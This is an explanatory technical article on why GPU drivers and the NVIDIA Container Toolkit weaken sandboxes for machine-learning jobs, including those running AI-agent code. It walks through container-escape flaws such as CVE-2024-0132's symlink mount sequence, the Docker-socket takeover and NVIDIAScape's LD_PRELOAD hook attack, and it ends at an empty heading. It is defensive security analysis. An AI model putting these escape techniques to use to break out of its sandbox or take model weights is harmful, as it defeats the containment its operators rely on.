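# GPU drivers and container toolkits as the weak point of sandboxed machine-learning jobs

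## What happens on the host when a sandboxed job uses a GPU?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that does the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. Developers train and run almost all large machine-learning models on GPUs, mostly on NVIDIA cards and through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. The card sits in an ordinary server, the host, whose main processor (the CPU) usually runs Linux. A program has to go through the host's software to use the card.

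When a host's owner has no reason to trust a program, the usual precaution is to run it in a sandbox, which is any arrangement meant to stop code from affecting or reading what lies outside it. A sandbox gives the program few ways to reach privileged software, but a GPU job needs more of them than an ordinary job does. It must use a large driver in the host's kernel, and it often depends on a privileged helper that gives the sandbox access to the GPU before the job starts. A flaw in either the driver or the helper can let the program bypass the sandbox's restrictions.

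Many organisations run code of this kind. Cloud providers rent GPUs to customers who bring their own programs, and several customers may share one cluster. In 2024 the cloud security company Wiz found a serious flaw in NVIDIA's container software, and reported that at some providers it allowed the takeover of an entire shared cluster. Other companies run outsiders' code as part of a product. *GPU Support*, from the gVisor project, recommends Google's gVisor sandbox to these companies, and the project makes a similar case for AI coding agents, which fetch dependencies, run code and debug it in a loop. Some research clusters hold the weights of a valuable model, which are the numbers produced by training, and anyone who has them and the matching code can run the model. Even a colleague's job on such a cluster can deserve distrust, because it may pull in third-party libraries or run code that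 an AI agent wrote.

### Containers, virtual machines and gVisor

A Linux program can compute in its own memory without help, but it makes a system call, a request to the operating system's kernel, to open a file, send a packet or start another program. The kernel has full control of the machine, so a bug in the code that handles a system call can give the caller the same control.

A container is a group of processes that the host's kernel isolates from others on the machine. The kernel does this with namespaces, which give the group its own view of files, processes and the network, and cgroups, which limit how much memory and processor time it can use. Container software usually adds a seccomp filter, which the kernel uses to restrict the system calls a process may make. A container has no kernel of its own, so every permitted call goes to the host's kernel, and whoever takes over that kernel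 controls every container on the machine.

A virtual machine has its own kernel. Programs inside it make system calls to this guest kernel, so an attacker who exploits a bug in it gains control of only the guest. To reach the host, the attacker must also break through the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. The interface between guest and hypervisor is usually much smaller than the full set of Linux system calls. Wiz's researchers regard containers as a weak security barrier and advise designers of shared systems to include at least one strong barrier, such as virtualization.

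gVisor's developers describe it as an application kernel, not a hypervisor or a system-call filter. Its main part, the sentry, reimplements much of the Linux kernel in Go and runs as an ordinary process. When the sandboxed program makes a system call, gVisor redirects it to the sentry, which handles it and manages the program's memory, threads and signals. When the sentry needs the host kernel, it makes its own system call, under a tight seccomp filter. The developers give a 2022 Linux flaw, CVE-2022-0185, as an example. An attacker in gVisor cannot reach the flaw directly, because the sentry has its own implementation of the namespace features involved. If the attacker has already taken over the sentry, the filter blocks the system calls that the exploit needs.

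Containers, gVisor and virtual machines all need a privileged driver to operate the GPU. Containers use the host's driver. So does gVisor, whose nvproxy component forwards a permitted set of driver commands to it. A virtual machine can instead receive a whole physical GPU and run the driver in its own kernel.

### One vector addition, from start to finish

NVIDIA distributes a small sample program that adds two lists of 50,000 numbers, element by element. When gVisor's developers ran it in their sandbox, it copied the input from host memory to the card, launched 196 blocks of 256 threads so that each addition had its own thread, copied the output back and checked the result. A CPU would do the same work with a short loop, but on a GPU host the job sets off a long chain of events, most of which the programmer never notices.

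The user's command goes to Docker, a common container tool, which writes a description of the container. A second program, containerd, fetches the container's image, which is the package of files it will contain, and manages the container from creation to deletion. A third, runc, creates the container. An ordinary container can't access a GPU because it lacks the files that lead to the driver and the libraries that use them. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a set of programs on the host, adds both.

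For years the toolkit did this with a hook, a program that the container runtime runs at a fixed point while creating a container. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, runc calls the hook after creating the container and before starting the program inside. The hook reads the container's configuration to find which GPUs to supply, then calls another tool to put the device files and libraries in place. Wiz's researchers point out that this moment is delicate because the hook works from the host, on a file tree that came from the image, before runc has applied all of the finished container's restrictions.

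Since version 1.18.0, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, the toolkit has instead generated by default a specification in the format of the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way to declare in advance which devices and files a container receives. NVIDIA has deprecated the older mode but still supports it, and gVisor's documentation says that gVisor works with that older mode. CDI still uses hooks. Before the job starts, a hook program supplied by NVIDIA creates symbolic links and updates the index of shared libraries in the container's file tree.

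The sample program now starts and loads `libcuda.so.1`, the central library of NVIDIA's closed-source user-mode driver. This driver turns CUDA calls into requests to the kernel driver. It runs inside the job's process, with the same privileges as the job.

*Hello World CUDA Analysis*, a post on the forum of the Snapcraft packaging project, records the system calls of a similar program that added two arrays of about a million numbers. The program, which ran on the older driver version 418, loaded `libcuda.so.1`, read information about the kernel driver, and opened three device files for reading and writing: `/dev/nvidiactl`, `/dev/nvidia0` and `/dev/nvidia-uvm`. A device file is a file-like interface to a driver. `/dev/nvidia0` represents the first card, `/dev/nvidiactl` is a control file common to all cards, and `/dev/nvidia-uvm` handles memory that the CPU and the GPU share.

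The three device files connect to NVIDIA's kernel driver, which runs with full privilege in the host's kernel. The driver consists of five loadable modules, according to NVIDIA's *Kernel Modules*. *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the design document for gVisor's GPU support, traces the first two files to the `nvidia.ko` module and the third to `nvidia-uvm.ko`.

The program controls the driver mostly through ioctl, a system call that sends a device driver a numbered command with a block of parameters. Early commands check that the versions of the two drivers match and list the available cards. Later commands create objects inside the kernel driver, such as an address space on the card and a channel for submitting work, and the program then refers to each object by number. One command carries a second layer of numbered commands. Even a minimal CUDA program exercises a good deal of privileged code.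 gVisor's developers found that such a program needs 14 commands to `nvidia.ko`, 10 to `nvidia-uvm.ko`, 13 classes of object and more than forty commands in the second layer.

The kernel driver also has to keep jobs apart. By default, it refuses requests that use objects created through another job's open control file. Namespaces and cgroups do not do this because the objects exist only inside the driver.

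Unlike the sample program, a malicious job can bypass the user-mode driver and send the kernel driver commands with parameters that `libcuda.so.1` would never produce. The French security firm Quarkslab notes that NVIDIA meant these commands for its own libraries, but that unprivileged users can open most of the device files and that NVIDIA's published header files give enough information to send the commands directly.

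**Memory.** The sample program keeps one copy of its data in the host's main memory and another in the card's own, and explicitly copies data between them. The program in the Snapcraft trace used unified virtual memory instead, which lets the CPU and GPU use the same addresses. If the GPU touches a page (a small block of memory) that is in main memory, the access causes a page fault, and `nvidia-uvm.ko` moves the page to the card. It moves the page back when the CPU needs it. A memory access on the card can therefore cause privileged code to run without any system call from the job. The sentry cannot intercept the GPU's page faults, so gVisor's developers had to let the sandboxed program map the driver's shared memory much as it would without a sandbox.

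**The work itself.** After the set-up, the job hardly needs the host's kernel. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, modified the open-source kernel driver to catch each batch of work at the moment of submission. They describe the following sequence:

1. The user-mode driver writes commands into a buffer.
2. It adds an entry to a queue, giving the buffer's address and length.
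3. It writes the channel's number to a "doorbell", a register on the card that the kernel driver mapped into the process during set-up.
4. The card reads the queue entry, fetches the commands and passes them to its copying or computing engines.

No ioctl occurs in these steps, so a filter on system calls can restrict the set-up but cannot inspect the work that follows.

The card fetches the commands by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads and writes the computer's main memory itself. It can fetch the vectors in the same way. In Yan and colleagues' tests on an NVIDIA A40 card, data sent to the card travelled inside the command buffer if it was smaller than 24 KiB. For larger transfers, the command held only a source and a destination address, and a dedicated copy engine moved the data. If each number takes four bytes, each vector in the example takes 200,000 bytes, so on that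 system the copy engine would move it. Another command starts the 50,176 threads, and a last copy brings the sums back. The card signals that it has finished by writing an agreed value to an agreed address.

**Limits on memory access.** The card's own memory management unit and the host's IOMMU restrict which memory the card can use. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the memory management unit translates the addresses in a process's GPU code into physical locations, using that process's own page tables. An entry in these tables can point to the card's memory or the host's. The kernel driver writes the tables and stores them in the card's memory, and a job's GPU code cannot normally touch them. The IOMMU limits which parts of the host's memory the card can reach by DMA, but it has to leave open any memory the driver deliberately shares with the card.

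**Firmware.** Modern NVIDIA cards also have a small management processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP). It handles initialization and management tasks that the driver used to perform on the CPU, and according to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, the driver uses it by default on every card since the Turing generation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes the GSP as the card's control plane. It runs closed firmware and communicates only with the kernel driver, through remote procedure calls. A job cannot address the GSP directly, but values that the job puts into an ioctl may reach the firmware if the kernel driver passes them on.

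### Where privileged code handles the job's input

The vector addition crosses four places where something more privileged than the job acts on material that the job supplied.

| Place | When it acts | What the job controls |
|---|---|---|
| Container toolkit and its hooks, on the host | While the container is being created | Files and links in the image, parts of the configuration |
| Kernel driver, in the host's kernel | During set-up, memory mapping and page faults | Command numbers, parameters, object numbers, the timing of calls |
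| GSP firmware, on the card | When the kernel driver sends it a request | Values that the kernel driver passes on |
| Memory hardware, on the card and the host | Whenever the card reads or writes memory | Addresses in GPU code and in copy commands |

The toolkit and the kernel driver are the most exposed because they are the first to process what the job supplies, and a bug in either can expose the host directly. The firmware and the memory hardware are harder to reach but can still be attacked. Lin and colleagues flipped bits in a GPU's memory, gained control of its page tables and then took over the host, even with the IOMMU switched on.

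A job that doesn't use the GPU involves none of the four. If the same addition runs as a loop on the CPU, the container needs no NVIDIA device files, and without them the job cannot send the driver an ioctl, map the doorbell or direct a DMA engine on the card. In gVisor, such a job interacts only with the sentry. However, Wiz's researchers found that installing the toolkit made it Docker's default runtime, so on a GPU host even a container that needs no GPU may start through NVIDIA's wrapper unless the operator selects the plain runtime for it.

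### What an escape would give an attacker beside model weights

On a cluster that holds model weights, an attacker who escapes to the host can read its files, which may include the weights or the credentials the host uses to fetch them from shared storage. In Wiz's demonstration, the researchers gained full access to the host's file system and could monitor network traffic and debug running processes.

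Encrypting the weights on disk doesn't protect them while a job is using them because, as Gu and colleagues observe, code and data must be in plaintext in the card's memory for the GPU to work on them. The kernel driver controls that memory, so on an ordinary system an attacker with the driver's privileges can read a model while another job is using it. Lin and colleagues extracted a language model's weights from GPU memory in this way, along with secret keys from a cryptographic library. They also changed a single branch in the GPU code of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's linear algebra library, and the accuracy of the models that used it fell from as much as 80% to zero. An intruder could therefore sabotage a training run or an evaluation as well as steal its model. These experiments used a workstation card with memory error correction switched off, so they show what an attacker can do with control of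 GPU memory but provide little evidence about how easily someone could gain that control in a well-run data centre.

Control of one host may not be enough to steal a large model, because the weights are often split across the GPUs of many machines. The attacker then needs access to the shared storage or the other hosts, and a way to move a very large amount of data out of the building. Controlling one host helps with both, because its credentials may give access to the storage and the cluster's scheduler, and the attacker can change any network rules that the host itself enforces.

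## How did a crafted container image take over the host in 2024?

In September 2024 NVIDIA fixed a flaw in its Container Toolkit (CVE-2024-0132) that let anyone who built a container image read every file on the host and then take control of it. Wiz published the full technical details in 2025. The first part of the attack required only a particular arrangement of files and links in the image. This made the host's root directory accessible inside the container before the container's own program started.

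### The hook's place in the start-up order

The toolkit inserts a wrapper, `nvidia-container-runtime`, into the usual chain of Docker, containerd and runc, just in front of runc. NVIDIA once maintained this program as a complete modified copy of runc, but since 2019 it has been a thin layer that edits the container's description and then calls the host's ordinary runc. The edit adds a prestart hook. In Wiz's account, the start-up then runs as follows:

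1. runc carries out its standard set-up of the new container.
2. runc calls the hook.
3. The hook calls `nvidia-container-cli` to put the device files and libraries in place.
4. runc takes over again, completes the set-up and applies the container's security restrictions.
5. runc starts the program that the image specifies.

The hook runs on the host's side of this process. The standard for container runtimes, as reproduced in a software library's documentation on Docs.rs, requires prestart hooks to run in the runtime's namespace, not the container's. According to a GitHub discussion of the standard, runc called these hooks while it was still creating the container. At that stage, little more than a finished set of mounts was guaranteed. The runtime might not yet have applied resource limits or the labels that SELinux and AppArmor, two Linux access-control systems, use to confine a process.

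Those missing restrictions matter less than where the hook runs, because they would have confined only the container's processes. The hook runs outside the container, with the host's view of the file system and enough privilege to create mounts.

### A check that the next step undid

Mounting a file or directory attaches it at a second place in the file tree, where it hides whatever was there before. The toolkit mounts some driver libraries from the host into the container. For backward compatibility, it also mounted libraries from the image's own `/usr/local/cuda/compat` directory into the container's standard library directory. Wiz's researchers concentrated on these mounts because whoever builds the image decides what the compat directory contains.

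They found a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. A program has this flaw if something it checks can change before it acts on the result. File paths often cause this problem because the kernel looks up a path afresh each time a program uses it. For example, a program might confirm that a path leads to an ordinary file. If someone replaces that file with a symbolic link, which redirects to another path, before the program opens it, the program will open whatever the link leads to.

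In an early check, the toolkit searched the compatibility directory for names that looked like shared libraries, then followed any symbolic links and `..` entries (which mean "one directory up"). It treated the container's root directory as the top of the tree, so an image could not get a path outside the container past this check. However, the toolkit never confirmed that each result was a file and not a directory, and a later filter looked only for certain version numbers in the names.

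The use came later, in a loop. For each path on the list, the toolkit added the container's location on the host to the front and asked the kernel to mount the result in the library directory. It did not check the path again. The attack worked because the loop's first mount changed what the second path meant:

1. The image contains two entries with suitable names in the compatibility directory. One is a directory and the other is an empty file. Both pass the check.
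2. The loop mounts the planted directory. At the place where the mount should go, the image has a symbolic link that leads back to the compatibility directory. The kernel follows the link, so the planted directory now covers the compatibility directory and hides the empty file.
3. The planted directory contains a symbolic link with the same name as the hidden file. The second path on the toolkit's list therefore leads to this link, which points upwards out of the container's file tree.
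4. The loop mounts the second path. The kernel follows the link to the host's root directory and attaches that directory inside the container.

This kind of link is harmless in a running container, because the kernel treats the container's root as the top of the file tree and a path cannot climb above it. But the toolkit was working from the host, where the container's files sit several levels down in Docker's storage directory. From there, the same link leads to the top of the host's file tree.

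Many flaws of this type are races, in which an attacker has to swap a file at the right instant and may need many attempts. Here the attacker didn't need to time anything, because the toolkit's own first mount always made the swap before the second mount. Checking that every library was a file would have stopped this sequence, but the toolkit would still have relied on paths that it had looked up earlier. NVIDIA's first patch left a way around it, which received its own identifier, CVE-2025-23359.

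### From reading the host's files to controlling the host

The toolkit mounted the host's root directory in the container as read-only. This was probably because the loop existed to supply libraries, which a program needs to read but should not change, and the toolkit treated the root directory like any other library. Wiz's researchers called the restriction frustrating, but it would not have hindered someone stealing model weights, who only needs to read them.

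The researchers used the Docker socket to turn read access into control of the host. A Unix socket is a special file through which programs on one machine exchange messages. Docker's main service runs on the host with full privileges and accepts commands through a socket named `docker.sock`. A read-only mount prevents programs from changing files. Sending a message through a socket does not change a file, and Wiz notes that Linux allows it even on a read-only mount. The containerd socket is open to the same attack.

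The program in the container could use Docker's socket to start a second, privileged container with write access to the host's files. This step required no further flaw, because Docker's service starts such containers for legitimate users. Security specialists already knew that a program could escape this way from a container with access to the socket. CVE-2024-0132 made that access possible from a container whose operator had never meant to expose the socket.

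The attacker had to control the image, not just run code in a container. If an operator built the image and an outsider supplied only a script, the script would have started after the hook had finished, too late to plant anything. The script could in principle change the container's files and wait for someone to restart the same container, however, since the hook runs at each start. Many services also let customers bring whole images, because machine-learning software has many dependencies that are convenient to package together.

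An attacker without an account on such a service could publish a poisoned image and wait for someone to download it, or break into an image store that an organisation already uses. Wiz therefore warned operators not to judge the urgency of the patch by whether a machine was exposed to the internet. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's co-founder and chief technology officer, said in CyberWire's *Exposing AI's Achilles heel* (2024) that researchers often download AI models they cannot verify, assuming that a container will isolate whatever is inside.

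### Why gVisor was vulnerable and CDI was not

gVisor intercepts the system calls that the sandboxed program makes. The toolkit's mounts came from a different program, outside the sandbox, before the sandboxed program existed. There was nothing for the sentry to intercept.

gVisor's developers had practical reasons to depend on NVIDIA's tool. Their gVisor design document weighed running the toolkit against reproducing its effects inside the sandbox, and described running it as the simplest course. Some changes to the host's side of the file tree were unavoidable in any case, because the sentry itself needs the real device files. The toolkit also rebuilds the container's index of libraries after it mounts them, which is harder to do if the mounts exist only inside the sentry.

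gVisor looks for NVIDIA's older hook in the container's description and, if it finds one, runs `nvidia-container-cli configure`, according to a7i's later proposal to change this arrangement, *feat(nvproxy): support nvidia-container-runtime csv mode*. An error report on GitHub places this command in the set-up of the gofer, a gVisor process that handles files for the sandbox. The flawed code was in the library behind that command, so gVisor ran it on the host just as an ordinary container runtime did.

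gVisor did handle the sandboxed program's later requests to open the host's files, but by then the host's root directory was mounted in the container's file tree, and gVisor had no rule to tell those files from the container's own. Wiz's tests confirmed that the flaw could put host files and directories inside a gVisor sandbox. The researchers also found that the takeover through the Docker socket might need adjustments to work with gVisor on some Linux distributions. Their evidence that an attacker could read host files under gVisor is therefore stronger than their evidence for full control of the host. gVisor's security team reviewed the account before Wiz published it.

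In the CyberWire interview, Luttwak ranked gVisor below a full virtual machine but said it still reduces the risk significantly. That seems fair for hostile system calls, which gVisor is designed to defend against, but this attack bypassed that defence. An operator who adds gVisor to a GPU host also has to consider every privileged program that sets up the sandbox from outside.

Systems that used CDI were not exposed to the flaw because they never ran the affected code. A CDI specification lists the files in advance, so the runtime does not have to search the image for libraries to mount. Wiz gives the example of Podman, an alternative to Docker that can request devices through CDI directly. In 2024, however, the toolkit did not use CDI by default. *CVE-2024-0132 Detail* (2024), the record in the US government's NVD, gives NVIDIA's description of the flaw, which states that the default configuration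 was vulnerable.

gVisor users could not simply switch, since gVisor supported only the older mode with NVIDIA's runtime, and a7i's proposal to support the newer modes was still a draft. Google's own Kubernetes service is a separate case, since it supplies GPUs to gVisor through different software.

### Clusters shared by several customers

Wiz's researchers originally wanted to know whether a shared GPU could leak one customer's models, prompts or data to another. Their earlier work on AI services, including Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, had shown them that providers tend to run models and training jobs as containers on shared machines, where several customers may use the same GPU. They began with NVIDIA's kernel modules and development tools, but switched their attention from the GPU to the toolkit after noticing how many opportunities it offered for escaping a container.

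An escape is more serious in such a service than on a machine with one user. Providers commonly use Kubernetes, software that distributes containers over many machines, or nodes. An attacker who escapes onto a node can read the data and secrets of every other container there. The node also holds credentials for communicating with the rest of the cluster. Wiz described how an attacker could use these credentials to attack the service's control systems and reach the source code, data and secrets of customers whose jobs had never run on that node.

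Wiz found the flaw exploitable at several cloud providers, including some where it exposed a whole shared cluster. The company does not name these providers, say how many it tested or describe how their clusters were arranged. Wiz's report is good evidence that such clusters existed in commercial services, but it does not show how common they were. Whether an attacker who takes over one node can also take over the cluster depends on what the node's credentials permit, which each provider decides.

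Amazon disclosed that it was affected. Wiz's database entry *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) records that the flaw affected Amazon's managed Kubernetes service and Bottlerocket, its operating system for running containers, and that Amazon released corrected versions of both by 2 October. Amazon had therefore distributed the vulnerable toolkit, but whether one Amazon customer could have reached another depends on what else separates their machines.

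### Dates, scores and the 35% estimate

Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA acknowledged the report two days later. By Wiz's timeline, NVIDIA released the fix on 26 September, though CRN's *5 Things To Know On ‘Critical’ Nvidia AI Vulnerability* dates NVIDIA's bulletin to the 25th. The fix came in version 1.16.2 of the toolkit, and all earlier versions were vulnerable. NVIDIA also released version 24.6.2 of its GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes cluster nodes.

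The vulnerability has two published severity scores on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and labels scores of 9.0 and above critical. NVIDIA scored it 9.0, and CERT-EU, which handles computer security for the European Union's institutions, repeated that score in *Critical Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024). Aqua Security's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) lists a score of 8.3, in the "high" band, and attributes it to the US National Vulnerability Database.

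The two scores match on damage but differ on two points about the attack. NVIDIA rated the attack as simple but requiring some basic privileges, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024). The lower score treats it as complex but requiring no privileges, as OSV's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) shows. The "complex" rating fits the flaw's official classification as a race condition. Both scores date from before Wiz published the details, which favour NVIDIA's rating of the attack as simple because the sequence of mounts does not depend on timing. In both scores, the attack also requires a user to run the image, but on a service that accepts customers' images, the attacker can be that user.

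Luttwak told CyberWire in November 2024 that Wiz had seen no attacks using the flaw. He said the company's view was very limited, because it monitors cloud environments and many GPUs run in private data centres. He thought the flaw took some effort to exploit, since an attacker has to build an image and get it published. That effort slows attacks through poisoned downloads much more than attacks on a service that lets customers run their own images. According to OpenCVE, the flaw is not on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

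The most widely repeated figure, that the flaw affected over 35% of cloud environments, comes from the title of Wiz's first announcement. Wiz based its estimate on an analysis of more than 100,000 public cloud environments, according to *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw could allow access to the underlying host* (Paganini, 2024), which gives the result as 33%. *Nvidia Container Vulnerability Allowing Complete Host Takeover Affects 35% of Cloud Environments* (Apostol, 2024) gives 35% in the headline and 33% in the text, and defines the figure as the share of environments running a vulnerable version of the toolkit. SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Security Flaw Exposes Cloud AI Systems to Host Takeover* instead describes it as a share of the cloud environments that use NVIDIA GPUs, which would be a much smaller group.

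Wiz sells cloud security, and its announcements of flaws also advertise its products. Its estimate could still be right, but its business affects how it gathers data. If the environments in the estimate belonged mainly to Wiz's customers, they were not a random sample of cloud users. The estimate also leaves out private data centres, where some of the most valuable models run.

Even an accurate count of vulnerable installations would exceed the number of organisations an attacker could have harmed. The toolkit comes preinstalled in many machine images, and some machines built from them may never start a GPU container. Wiz advised operators to patch first where the toolkit was definitely in use and where untrusted images might run.

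## Was the 2024 flaw an isolated mistake in the container toolkit?

The flaw was not isolated. NVIDIA fixed CVE-2024-0132 in September 2024 and had disclosed at least seven more flaws in the Container Toolkit by July 2026. In most of them, as in the first, a privileged program on the host acted on files or settings that the image's author could choose. This pattern suggests a fault in the design as well as in particular lines of code, although each mistake was a familiar kind.

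The next disclosures came within months. According to NVIDIA, version 1.17.0 fixed a flaw in which symbolic links created while a container was starting could lead outside its file tree (CVE-2024-0134). In January 2025 NVIDIA disclosed that a crafted image could lead to changes in a program on the host (CVE-2024-0135), according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Researchers have published much more about two later flaws, CVE-2025-23359 and CVE-2025-23266. Both involve the toolkit's support for CUDA compatibility libraries, the feature behind the original flaw.

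### The incomplete first patch

NVIDIA's September 2024 patch, version 1.16.2, did not fully close the gap between checking a path and mounting it. The security company Trend Micro found the remaining flaw, CVE-2025-23359, while reviewing the patch. In February 2025 its disclosure programme, the Zero Day Initiative, published an advisory that traces the flaw to the function that mounts the files. The function did not lock what it was working on, so something else could change it partway through.

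Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data*, published in April 2025, outlines a possible attack. The attacker runs two malicious images, connected through a shared volume by a symbolic link, and exploits a race condition to reach the host's file system. The attacker then takes over the host through the container software's sockets, as in the 2024 attack. That earlier attack needed only one image and did not depend on timing. The need for a second image suggests that the first patch blocked the simple sequence of mounts, but that another container could still change the files at the right moment.

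In February 2025 NVIDIA released version 1.17.4, which disabled the feature by default instead of correcting the check again. The toolkit no longer mounts compatibility libraries from the image into the container's library directory by default, according to NVIDIA's description in GCVE (2025). Operators can restore the old behaviour with a setting, and Trend Micro found version 1.17.4 vulnerable only with that setting on. Versions up to 1.17.3 were vulnerable by default.

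The default configuration of the latest version had therefore been safe from this flaw for about two months when Trend Micro's article appeared. For about four and a half months before those two months, an operator who had promptly installed the September patch was still exposed.

The change also made things less convenient for users. The compatibility libraries let a container built for a newer version of CUDA run on a host with an older driver. AWS's *Release Notes Archive* told users of Amazon's machine images to add the libraries' directory to `LD_LIBRARY_PATH`, a setting that tells a program where to look for libraries. This is much safer for the host, because the job's process finds the libraries with its own privileges and no host program has to mount them.

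Trend Micro reported a second problem, in Docker on Linux, that could make a host unusable. When someone creates containers with several mounts of a certain shared type, entries can stay in the host's mount table after the containers stop. The table can grow until Docker can't start new containers and administrators can't log in remotely. Docker's security team replied that anyone with access to Docker's command interface already has the equivalent of full control of the host. The team was unsure whether the fault was in Docker or in the Linux kernel. The problem does not depend on NVIDIA's toolkit, so it is weak evidence about NVIDIA's design.

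### NVIDIAScape and the inherited environment

In version 1.17.5 NVIDIA brought back support for the compatibility libraries through a new hook named `enable-cuda-compat`. In May 2025 two Wiz researchers, Nir Ohfeld and Shir Tamari, broke the toolkit at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays for working attacks on widely used products. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) records a prize of $30,000. NVIDIA published a bulletin on 15 July that identified the flaw as CVE-2025-23266 and rated its severity 9.0. Two days later, Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explained how the attack worked.

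The attack uses environment variables, which are named text values that a program receives when it starts. An image's author can set them for the program that runs in the container. The standard Linux variable `LD_PRELOAD`, which developers use for debugging, makes a program load a chosen library before any others. The image's author already chooses the container's program, so setting `LD_PRELOAD` for it gives them no extra power over it, but the variable is dangerous if a privileged program on the host receives it.

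The new hook was a createContainer hook. The toolkit added it to the container's description without specifying any environment variables, and the container runtime passed it the ones from the image. The hook's working directory was the root of the container's file system, so one of these variables could point to a library inside the image. The hook loaded that library when it started, and the attacker's code ran with full privileges.

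At this point the runtime has created the container's mount namespace but has not yet made the container's file tree the root directory, so the hook can still reach the host's files. Wiz demonstrated the attack with a malicious image whose build file was three lines long. The planted library wrote a file to the host's root directory. The attacker did not need to win a race or use the Docker socket, and had full control of the host from the start, not just read access.

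The inheritance came from an interaction between two projects, runc and the container toolkit. In *CVE 2025-23266*, the blogger kidbomb points to a comment in runc's source code about hooks that have no environment of their own. In it, runc's developers write that these hooks get the container's environment, which they call "a de facto historical thing" and are afraid to change. The code beside the comment handles startContainer hooks, which are not the type Wiz exploited, so the comment does not fully explain the behaviour behind the flaw. Even so, it shows that a toolkit developer could have followed the written standard for container runtimes and still been surprised by runc's behaviour.

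NVIDIA's fix, version 1.17.8, gives each hook one environment variable of its own, which turns debugging off. In *NVIDIA Container Escape CVE 2025-23266 (aka NVIDIAEscape)*, kidbomb compared the container descriptions before and after the change. The fix works because the hook's list of variables is no longer empty, so the runtime doesn't fill it with the image's variables. The new variable's content doesn't matter for security. In its release notes, NVIDIA mentions only that it added a variable to hooks, so an operator reading them would not have recognised a fix for a critical flaw.

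The flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, with a qualification about CDI discussed below. For the GPU Operator, Wiz lists versions up to 25.3.1, but SC Media, citing NVIDIA's bulletin, puts the limit at 25.3.0. The affected versions were not all equally exposed. In tests on version 1.17.7, kidbomb had to change a setting before the compatibility hook would run. This agrees with NVIDIA's release notes, which describe a new default method in that version for handling the libraries. Wiz does not mention the need to change a setting.

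Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* reports an estimate that the flaw affected about 37% of cloud services. Wiz's account refers only to "thousands of organizations". The 37% figure is close to the 33% and 35% published for the 2024 flaw and needs the same caution. It may also include machines whose settings kept the vulnerable hook from running. GCVE (2025) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 18 July 2025.

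| Flaw | What the attacker controls | Assumption in the host's software | What the fix changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Files and links in the image | A path still leads where it led at the time of the check | Version 1.16.2 changed the mounting code but left a race in it |
| CVE-2025-23359 | Files and links, and the moment at which they change | A path still leads where it led at the time of the check | Version 1.17.4 stopped mounting the image's compatibility libraries by default |
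| CVE-2025-23266 | Environment variables and a library in the image | The environment that a hook inherits is harmless | Version 1.17.8 gave each hook an environment variable of its own |

### What CDI removes and what it leaves

With the Container Device Interface (CDI), the toolkit doesn't have to search the image for libraries. According to NVIDIA's descriptions in AVID (a database of AI vulnerabilities) and GCVE, neither mounting flaw affects systems that use CDI.

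CDI did not protect against NVIDIAScape. NVIDIA's list of affected versions includes the note "CDI mode only for versions prior to 1.17.5", which most naturally means that those older versions were vulnerable only in CDI mode. This makes technical sense, because the older mode relied on a prestart hook, which Wiz describes as running in a clean environment. The security company ZeroPath, writing about a related flaw, instead takes the same qualification to mean that CDI mode was safe from 1.17.5 onwards. On either reading, CDI users were exposed before 1.17.5, so an operator who had moved to CDI in 2024 to avoid the first flaw could have been vulnerable to this one.

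This is because CDI still relies on hooks to finish setting up the container. The hooks no longer take libraries from the image, but they still work on a file tree that came from it. The related flaw, CVE-2025-23267, was in the hook that rebuilds the index of shared libraries. Researchers at Huawei Cloud reported it, and NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8 as well.

NVIDIA had already begun to strengthen that hook. From version 1.17.5, the hook ran the host's indexing program from a copy in memory, and from 1.17.7 it ran in isolated namespaces. According to NVIDIA's change list, version 1.18.1 also switched to `os.Root`, a feature of the Go programming language that confines file operations to one directory, even when a path contains symbolic links. This is a more general remedy than another check on a particular path, provided that the toolkit uses it for every operation on the image's files.

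NVIDIA made CDI the default in October 2025, with version 1.18.0, but the change may not reach every container. According to the change list for the first test version of 1.18.0, the separate runtime hook still uses legacy mode by default. Only this hook runs when, for example, a container is started with Docker's `--gpus` option, according to earlier release notes. A host with a current toolkit may therefore still use legacy mode for these containers, and an operator who wants CDI should check which mode each container uses.

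### gVisor's dependence on the older mode

In January 2026, three months after NVIDIA changed its container runtime's default mode, gVisor's guide still listed legacy mode as the only one supported. gVisor users who relied on that runtime had to keep using a mode that NVIDIA was phasing out. NVIDIA still supports legacy mode, so these users can still get fixes, but they continue to depend on the code path that contained both mounting flaws.

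The newer modes put the GPU's device files and mounts directly into the container's description. Under a7i's proposal, gVisor would recognise a GPU request from those entries, skip NVIDIA's newer hooks, and run `nvidia-container-cli configure` only when it found the legacy hook. This would remove the privileged library-mounting step from gVisor's start-up for containers in the newer modes. The proposal was still an unmerged draft in March 2026.

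gVisor doesn't inherently need NVIDIA's toolkit, since it also works with the device plugin of Google's Kubernetes service. It had not yet integrated NVIDIA's Kubernetes plugin, however, so its guide warns that other Kubernetes environments might not work.

### Flaws disclosed in 2026

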